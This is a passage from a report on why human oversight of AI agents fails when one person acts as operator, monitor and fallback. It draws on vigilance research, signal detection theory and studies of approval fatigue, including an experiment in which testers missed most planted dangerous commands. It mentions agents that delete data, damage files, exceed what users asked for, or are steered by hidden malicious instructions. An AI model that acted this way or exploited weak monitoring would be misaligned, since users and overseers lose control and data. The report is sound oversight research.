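# Doing, watching and standing by: how human oversight of AI fails when one person holds all three roles

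## The three roles and what each one demands

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an AI system at work so that they can notice and correct its errors. Much of it now concerns AI agents, which use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each step. The person who oversees an agent usually also decides what it should do, does some of the work, and repairs the result when the agent fails. Pilots, plant operators and drivers of partly automated cars had a similar mix of jobs before AI agents existed, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured how this mix affects them.

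In an invented but ordinary example, an engineer asks a coding agent at 10:00 to move a service's user records to a new database, then starts writing a payment feature herself in another window. At 10:10 the agent requests permission to run a command, and she reads it and approves it. Eleven more requests arrive over the next half hour. She approves those too, reading less of each as the payment code gets harder. At 10:45 a colleague messages her that customers cannot log in. One of the twelve commands deleted a table that the login page still used. The agent tries to repair the damage and fails, so she stops it. At 11:00 she is still reading a log to find out what happened to a database whose new layout she has never seen.

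While she wrote the payment feature and told the agent what to build, she was an **operator**, the person who does the task or directs the AI towards their own goal. When the agent asked her for permission, she became a **monitor**, the person or system that watches the AI's work to notice errors. At 10:45 she became the **fallback**, the person or system that takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. *Overseer* is a looser word for anyone who is supposed to notice and correct an AI's errors, whichever role they hold.

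Different people can hold these roles. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the user who operates an AI system may not be one of the people who oversee it, and that a team can share the oversight. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a person who spots a failure may also hand the intervention to somebody else. The roles differ enough in what they require that it matters how they are assigned.

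| | Operator | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | On the task, which keeps supplying things to react to | On the AI's work, through long stretches when nothing goes wrong | Free for other things until the call comes, then needed in full |
| Current knowledge | Comes from doing the work | What the AI is doing, and what correct work would look like | The state of the whole task at the moment of failure, including what the AI changed |
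| Practised skill | Doing the task in normal conditions | Recognising errors, some of them rare | Diagnosing faults and doing the task by hand in abnormal conditions |
| Time | Mostly self-paced | Enough to check a step before it takes effect | Enough to rebuild knowledge before the harm becomes permanent |
| Authority | To choose the goal and the method | To refuse or pause a step, or to alert someone who can | To stop the AI and undo or replace its work |

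The engineer had all the authority listed in the table. But her attention was on the payment feature instead of monitoring, so by 10:45 she didn't know enough to act as the fallback.

### Supervising a machine

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for directing a machine that does the detailed work itself. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology largely developed the concept. In *Automation*, he divides supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. In this report's terms, the operator plans and programs, the monitor watches, and the fallback intervenes. Diagnosis does not fit neatly into either the monitor's role or the fallback's. Sheridan assigned all six functions to one supervisor, and conceded that even with this breakdown it is hard to say what the proper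 human role is in a given setting.

Software developers who use agents do something close to this. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes each on a task from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the agent. The researchers identified seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets (turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable). These stages include all three roles, and a single developer moves between them in loops. The stages may resemble Sheridan's framework partly because the researchers explained it to the participants before they drew, though they also told them not to feel bound by it.

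Park and colleagues also note that the comparison with older machines is limited, because Sheridan's automation largely executed goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent has much more freedom to decide how to reach the goal. A monitor therefore has to judge the agent's choice of method as well as its execution. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the signals an overseer of AI must interpret are often probabilistic and changing, and that a proper intervention may mean altering the model or its data. The engineer can restore the table the agent deleted, but she cannot retrain the agent.

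### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight rely heavily on the phrase "human in the loop", which for a long time had no agreed meaning. The loop probably comes from control engineering, where it is the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), who came from universities, carmakers and research institutes on three continents, disagreed among themselves about what the loop was. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, the paper they wrote, classifies drivers by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the driving situation, which can include what the automation is doing. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors without controlling is *on* the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The paper treats these as points along a continuum.

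The definitions are for driving, but an engineer who clicks "approve" on a command she has not read is like the inattentive driver whose hands are on the wheel. Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for a more lasting condition, in which a person has lost the awareness or skill needed to take back a task from a machine.

Merat and colleagues hold that monitoring requires *situation awareness*, so looking at the road is not enough. They take the term from Mica Endsley, who defined it in 1995 as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. The engineer could have seen that a command deleted a table, and understood that the table held user records, without foreseeing that the login page would fail as soon as a customer tried it. A permission request shows her the command but gives her little help in working out the consequences.

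### What the driving levels ask of the person in the seat

The best-known attempt to define such roles is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who does what. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over at once when needed, so the driver is both monitor and fallback. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving within set conditions and monitors its own performance. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond when the car signals them to. At Level 4 the car provides its own fallback and can reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop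 on the hard shoulder, without human help.

The standard distinguishes monitoring from being *receptive*. Someone who hears a fire alarm, for example, has not necessarily been monitoring it. Being receptive takes much less attention, but it also means the person knows less when the alarm sounds, which is why the time a driver needs to take over matters so much at Level 3.

SAE uses "role" to mean what the design expects of a person, whatever that person does. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. This makes sense for classifying cars, since a car's class should not change every time somebody looks at a phone. But a defined role is very weak evidence of safety, because the person assigned to it may not be performing it.

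### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why people perform these leftover roles badly is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. The paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on other people's studies.

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator's two main duties are then to watch the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Both depend on what operators learn by running the process themselves, which they no longer do once it is automated.

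Manual skill is the first to fade when an operator stops using it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only been watching may now handle the plant like a novice. The loss matters more because people take over when something is already wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so the person standing by should be more skilled and less busy than average.

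Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, since people recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace it. She also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s were former manual operators, and they relied on skills that their successors would never have had the chance to learn.

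An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this, and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it may look. One reason was laboratory findings on how quickly people stop noticing rare events. The other applies even to an alert operator. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does. If it decides faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough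 to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

That last step is probably too strong for AI agents. It assumes that somebody can fully specify the decisions in advance, which isn't true of much of the work people delegate to agents. The engineer knows things about her customers and her company's systems that she never told the agent, so she can contribute even if the agent writes better database code. Only part of the rest of the argument applies to software. Writing software requires little of the fine timing needed to work a valve by hand. But knowing the current state of the work matters as much in a codebase as in a refinery, and writing the code is one of the main ways engineers learn it.

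*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to agents bluntly: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Bainbridge's claim was more qualified. She wrote that if alarms go off often during the day, the operator gets plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. Likewise, an engineer whose agent breaks something every morning stays in practice. The problem arises as the agent improves, which leads to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

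Better technology has not solved the problem so far. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed three domains and found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies persisted, and new ones had appeared in cloud computing. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to their own profession, whose usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can each worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

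### Conflict, ambiguity and vacancy

Bainbridge's operator at least knew what the job was. A person who holds several roles may also not know which job they are meant to be doing, and *role confusion* is the general term here for three ways this happens.

In a **conflict**, one person's roles demand different things at the same time. The engineer cannot give full attention to both the payment code and the agent's twelfth command, and only the payment code has her name on it. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

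**Ambiguity** means that the person does not know which role they currently hold. For example, a driver reads email on the motorway, where the car needs only a fallback-ready user, and keeps reading after the car switches to a mode that needs a supervisor. Marketing terms such as "Level 2-Plus" can blur the line further. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind the SAE standard insisted that this level does not exist and that "there are no in-betweens". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels, and found a gap between the clarity the taxonomy offers and what those groups understand. It also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to write.

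A **vacancy** arises when nobody holds a role that others assume is filled. An engineer submits the agent's code without reading it closely, because a colleague will review it. The colleague sees that the tests pass, assumes the engineer has read the code, and approves it. If asked who the monitor was, each would sincerely name the other. Bainbridge raised a mechanical version of this problem by asking who notices when an alarm system stops working, if it monitors the plant because people cannot.

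### Why one person ends up with all three

The most obvious reason to give one person all three roles is cost. A second person who only watches, or only waits, must be paid a salary and on most days produces nothing visible, while the engineer is already at her desk. Bainbridge observed that people often remain in automated systems because automating some mode of operation would cost more than the product justifies, or because the public will not accept a dangerous system with no human in it. Neither reason concerns how well people can do the remaining work. Once someone has to be there anyway, giving that person another duty seems to add no cost.

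The other reason is an assumption that a person who is present can do whatever the moment requires. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, argue that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice, and that users often have to check agents and fix their mistakes. They interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced and 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers were about as well placed as anyone to oversee an agent, but they still had difficulty reviewing the code that agents produced. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers expect less experienced developers to find oversight harder.

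There is also a reasonable case for merging the roles. The person who set the goal is often the best judge of whether the agent has met it, and Bainbridge's paradox was that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". A separate fallback person, brought in from another team at 10:45, would have known even less about that database than the engineer did.

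## Watching for rare errors

The research behind Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring began during the Second World War. British radar operators flying long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines missed more the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a deliberately simple version of the job in his laboratory.

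### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

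Detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. Many later experiments found the same pattern. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the **vigilance decrement**.

Shalev concludes that sustained performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, took a milder view after pooling 37 studies of simple visual signals. The decline in attention was small, and nearly all of it came within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced a larger decline, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also criticized the studies because most gave people too little practice and hardly any measured how well they could detect the signal before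 the watch began. The decline is real, but a 10 percent loss would not explain why an engineer barely reads the commands she approves.

In one of Mackworth's variations, people watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and they detected fewer skips overall. After an hour, a message told them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A different group learned in advance that more signals would come when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect on their detection. Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption for the improvement in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, since urging people to pay attention had no effect. The telephone group was also on call for something else while watching, as a fallback is, and this reduced their detections even before the phone rang.

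### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

A monitor who catches fewer errors than before may have become worse at telling good from bad, or just more reluctant to object. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate looks the same in both cases. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two.

Suppose every command the agent proposes makes the engineer suspicious to some degree. Harmful commands make her more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she has to draw a line somewhere and stop whatever falls above it. When she stops a harmful command she scores a hit, and when she stops a harmless one she raises a false alarm. Let H be the share of harmful commands she stops and F the share of harmless ones. Then

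d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, 16% about −1). **Sensitivity**, d′, is the distance between the average harmful command and the average harmless one, in standard deviations of suspicion. The **criterion**, c, is the position of her line relative to the midpoint between them. A higher c means that she needs more convincing before she stops anything. These formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of command.

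In this invented example, her hit rate falls from 80% to 60% in three different ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| She needs more convincing | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| She tells good from bad less well | 60% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| She approves a quarter of commands unread | 60% | 3.8% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If only her criterion has shifted, she can still see what is wrong with a bad command but lets it pass anyway. Changing what she expects or the consequences of her mistakes, for instance by having her manager stop complaining about delays, would restore her hit rate. If her sensitivity has fallen, the same changes would do harm, because she would have to stop about 32% of all harmless commands to get back to 80% hits with a d′ of 1.3. She would instead need better information, such as a list of the services that use the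 table, or more time per command.

In the last row, she makes no judgment on a quarter of the commands because she doesn't read the prompt, so improving what it says won't help with them. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, and the numbers in the table show why.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether people on a long watch become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from noise, or stricter about what they report. Most early experiments found that people became stricter while their sensitivity held steady. Sensitivity fell mainly when events came fast and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

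Klein and Feltmate explain why some of those measured losses may be artefacts. Monitors usually raise very few false alarms, and a rate near zero can't fall much further. Suppose the engineer stops none of 50 harmless commands, and a standard correction counts this as 1%. If she then adopts a stricter criterion, stopping a command only on stronger evidence, her hits might drop from 80% to 60%. Her false-alarm rate can't drop too, so her calculated d′ falls from 3.2 to 2.6, even though she may still tell harmful commands from harmless ones as well as ever. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that counted lapses separately, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, similarly report that a stricter criterion and lapses are the robust predictors in the latest studies.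 Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss loss of sensitivity altogether.

### One bad action in a thousand

Mackworth's signals were frequent compared with the serious mistakes of a good agent. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful. If p is that share, the number of harmless actions the engineer stops for every harmful one she catches is

(1 − p)F / pH

At her starting rates, she raises 999 × 0.05 / 0.80, or about 62, false alarms for each error she catches, so nearly all her objections are wrong. If she becomes stricter about when to object, as in the second row of the table, the number drops to about 22 and her day goes more smoothly. If her sensitivity falls instead, the number rises to about 241.

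The stricter line doubles the share of harmful actions she lets through, from 20% to 40%, but she has little chance to notice. At forty commands a day, she would see a harmful one about once in five weeks, while she deals with false alarms every day.

People who search images for a living look for similarly rare targets. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The paper also points out that the signal in older vigilance experiments, such as Mackworth's skip, was gone in a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, so screening is the closer comparison in this respect.

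People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the image stays in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this **prevalence effect**.

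*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people were much stricter about reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but there was no reliable effect on sensitivity. One leading account adds a second threshold, for how long people search before giving up. The 1.8 average may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. In most of the experiments, the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of searches. Few experiments went below 1%, so most of the data don't cover rates as low as one in a thousand.

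Telling people after every search whether they had been right made the shift larger, by roughly another standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect for jobs where feedback comes late or never. An engineer's feedback is partly immediate and partly delayed. She sees within seconds that a command ran without an error message, which feels like confirmation, but she may not learn that it deleted a table until a customer tries to log in. It is uncertain whether this kind of feedback makes people stricter in the same way, though a 2026 experiment has since shown people actual permission prompts.

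The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), planting known targets among the searches mainly helped people find targets of the same kind, which limits how much seeded errors could help a person monitoring an agent.

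### Watching while doing something else

So far the monitor has had no other task, apart from waiting for a telephone. The main evidence on what happens when she also has other work comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In this study, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

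The researchers varied what share of malfunctions the automated routine detected. For some people the share stayed constant, at a high or a low level. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than people whose rate kept changing. But when watching the systems was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how the rate varied.

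So the failures were visible enough, but people missed them when they had other things to do and the automation always behaved the same way. Researchers call this **automation complacency**, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. The engineer with her payment feature is in a similar position. The experiment is the best reason to think that doing and watching compete for attention.

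The comparison isn't exact. Manual tracking occupies the eyes and hands almost continuously, whereas a prompt will still be there when a programmer stops to read it. But a coding problem is easier to lose track of after looking away. The experiment also doesn't offer much of a remedy, since no company will make its agent worse every ten minutes to keep people alert. Experience seems unlikely to help either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

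Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch and still got worse, which appears to conflict with Parasuraman's findings. Session length may explain part of the difference, because Parasuraman's sessions ended at about the point where the drop in Mackworth's became clear. The signals also differed. Taking away a monitor's other work may therefore allow good monitoring for half an hour but not for an afternoon.

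### Tired, bored or economising

One of three competing explanations for the vigilance decrement is that watching depletes a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. This fits the finding that people do worse when they see more events per minute, even if the chance that each event is a signal stays the same. The *Vigilance and Target Detection* chapter treats the rate of harmless background events as probably the most powerful influence on performance. An agent that asks permission for every trivial file read therefore makes its monitor worse at responding to the commands that matter.

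Another explanation is **underload**, meaning that the task offers too little to hold attention, so the mind wanders. The same chapter describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources and performed nearly as well after several hours as at the start, though they still missed a fair number of signals. In another experiment, using three displays made performance decline from the first signal. Having more to do evidently helps up to a point, but nobody seems to know in advance where that point is.

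The last explanation is that watchers **allocate their effort sensibly**. They start out expecting more signals than there are, perhaps because the practice session had plenty, and become stricter about reporting them as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which people at first reported more signals than actually appeared, then moved towards the actual rate. This explains a shift in criterion well, but it doesn't explain as well why a short rest restores performance, since the watcher presumably still remembers how rare signals are. Jumping spiders also show the decrement, and caffeine reduces it in them, which suggests that at least some of it has a more basic cause than a judgement about how much effort the job deserves.

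Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation is enough and that several often operate at once. They also complain that researchers usually test a favourite theory against only one rival before declaring it correct. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise find no unified theory that covers the different forms of the decrement. The disagreement matters to anyone planning a monitor's day because each explanation implies a different remedy. A depleted monitor needs fewer prompts, a bored one might benefit from more to do, and one who has correctly concluded that errors are rare needs a reason to keep looking.

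### What breaks and shorter watches achieve

Rest should help under almost any of these explanations, and there is good evidence that it does. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock. Much shorter breaks also help. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. In another, people reacted faster after an interruption at 40 minutes, and a longer interruption helped more.

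Shortening the watch helps less than one might expect because vigilance declines early. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, most declines are complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss occurs within the first 15. If a company cuts its monitoring shifts from two hours to thirty minutes, people spend less time at their least vigilant, but most of the decline still happens during each shift. Fifteen-minute shifts would work better but would require many more people or breaks.

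Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decrement in Mackworth's experiments, although feedback has been found to make the prevalence effect worse. The two findings may be compatible, because being told what you missed is different from being told repeatedly that you were right to let something through. People who first practised with frequent signals also detected more signals later, whether those signals were frequent or rare.

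*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) goes too far in claiming that neither training nor interface changes can repair the weakness of human monitoring of AI. Simple measures such as breaks work well against some of that weakness, but a rested engineer still returns to the same payment feature and the same one-in-a-thousand odds of an error.

### Is "complacency" the right word?

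The word "complacency" suggests a fault of character. Parasuraman and colleagues, who put it in quotation marks in their title, measured how many failures people caught. Calling someone complacent in the ordinary sense also requires a standard for how often they should have checked, and a person who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be meeting that standard.

Suppose reading a command properly takes the engineer one minute, one command in 1,000 is harmful, and she catches 80% of the harmful ones she reads. If we ignore the time she loses to false alarms, reading every command saves time only if the average harmful one would set her back more than 1,250 minutes of work, or about 21 hours. It easily could if she is working on a database of customer records, but it won't if she is working on a throwaway prototype.

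A similar sum applies to how strict she should be once she does read. If letting a harmful command through costs as much as *k* needless stops, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / pk] / d′

With a d′ of 2.5 and *k* at 100, this gives about 0.9, close to the line of the engineer who "needs more convincing" in the table, so her drift would have brought her nearer to the best policy. With *k* at 1,000, the best criterion is almost exactly zero, which catches 89% of harmful commands and stops 11% of harmless ones, and she has drifted badly in the wrong direction. If all mistakes were equally bad, she ought to catch only about 7% of harmful commands. Whether she is complacent therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be, and often nobody has told her. Much of the harm also falls on customers and colleagues, so she can be rational about her own time and still check far too little for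 everyone else.

This defence works only if she knows how reliable the agent is. She can learn very little from ten commands without visible trouble, because an agent that got one command in ten wrong would still produce such a run about 35% of the time. A long record is better evidence, but only for the kind of work it covers, and the agent may never have handled a move to a new database for her. Parasuraman's experiment shows that people who could catch the failures when they had nothing else to do stopped catching them when they had other work. It is hard to blame that on character when the same person may do the job well with one task and badly with three. The experiment doesn't settle whether people were sampling rationally. A rational sampler should check poor automation more often than good automation, but the result that Parasuraman and colleagues stress is the difference between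 constant and changing reliability.

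## When the user of an AI agent is also its overseer

In Parasuraman's experiment, people monitored the automation poorly when they also had other work to do. Most AI agents put their users in this position by design. The person who requests the work wants it finished, but also has to judge whether the agent's next step is safe each time it stops to ask. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it reassured users that "you're always in control" because the agent would request permission before doing anything of consequence. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the announcement to show how companies make the user the safety mechanism.

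The two roles also give the engineer different incentives. As an operator, she benefits from approving each command because it brings the database move closer to completion. If she refuses, she has to explain why and wait for another attempt. A monitor with no stake in the move would weigh only the risk.

The prompt itself gives her little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file, for file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and counted user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a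 request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

### Approval fatigue

**Approval fatigue** is the habit of approving an agent's actions without reading them, which users develop after repeated approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this habit among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some users avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and others turn the prompts off.

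For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Fewer than half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said constant approvals defeated the point of being faster, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

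Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the product's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

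Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because nearly all commands are harmless. The engineer in the earlier signal detection example, who read every command and raised false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones, would have approved about 95% of all commands. Once she required stronger evidence before objecting, she would have approved almost 99%. A user who reads every prompt could therefore also approve 97% of them.

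The gap between prompts and plans is more informative, but approving a plan is a different kind of decision. People can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. When the engineer rejects a plan, she is acting mostly as an operator deciding what she wants built.

A survey of 203 developers suggests that people supervise agents largely from this point of view. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked the developers what made them step in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command that the agent was about to run. Some of this difference may be because dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

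But the same developers checked code much more carefully than actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among less careful reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers hand over the finished code and have to answer questions about it, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

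Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Something the survey didn't measure, such as the kind of work developers do, probably accounts for both, since hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. All of these figures are self-reported, so they can't show how many bad commands anyone would have caught.

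### One dangerous command

To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran if they did.

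The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout the session.

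Five out of six testers missed the command even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may have already picked up the habit of approving prompts without checking them from other agents. The later drop from 17% to 5% in the share who caught the command looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor assigned the dangerous command's position at random. If it didn't, the late group would have contained more people who clicked quickly, because they were more likely to reach 50 prompts. A decline within each person is still the more likely explanation, given how often vigilance experiments have found one.

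The 13.6% is harder to apply to an engineer at her own desk. The testers had no customer records to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they paid less attention when an agent worked in a controlled environment, and 31% of the survey respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects. For these reasons, people whose own data is at risk should do better than the testers did.

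On the other hand, the testers knew they were under evaluation, and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas the one that broke the engineer's login page looked like an ordinary part of moving a database. The swapped command may also have been unrelated to the tester's work, which should have made it easier to notice, since 64% of Salerno's respondents said they look harder at unexpected requests. The true rate for working engineers could be well above or well below 13.6%. The experiment does show that giving a person the chance to refuse an obviously dangerous command is far from enough to stop it.

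Anthropic also reports only how many dangerous commands the testers and the automated check caught, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Without false-alarm rates, we can't calculate sensitivity, meaning how well either one distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. We also can't tell whether testers who missed a dangerous command had read it and thought it acceptable or had never read it.

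The company has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the experiment to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. But an outside vendor recorded the approvals, and a favorable choice of commands could not by itself explain a gap between 14% and 89%. The broader claim, that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user in real work, needs more evidence.

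Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm.

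In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's other main claim, that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also supports the finding about people. In this experiment, a simulated agent took actions that went beyond the user's request during a simulated working day. Salerno and colleagues, who summarise the results, report that when participants could set standing rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them. Most of the actions that overstepped the request went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. Participants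 evidently wanted to make these decisions themselves, but they made them badly.

### Checking hard and missing the fault

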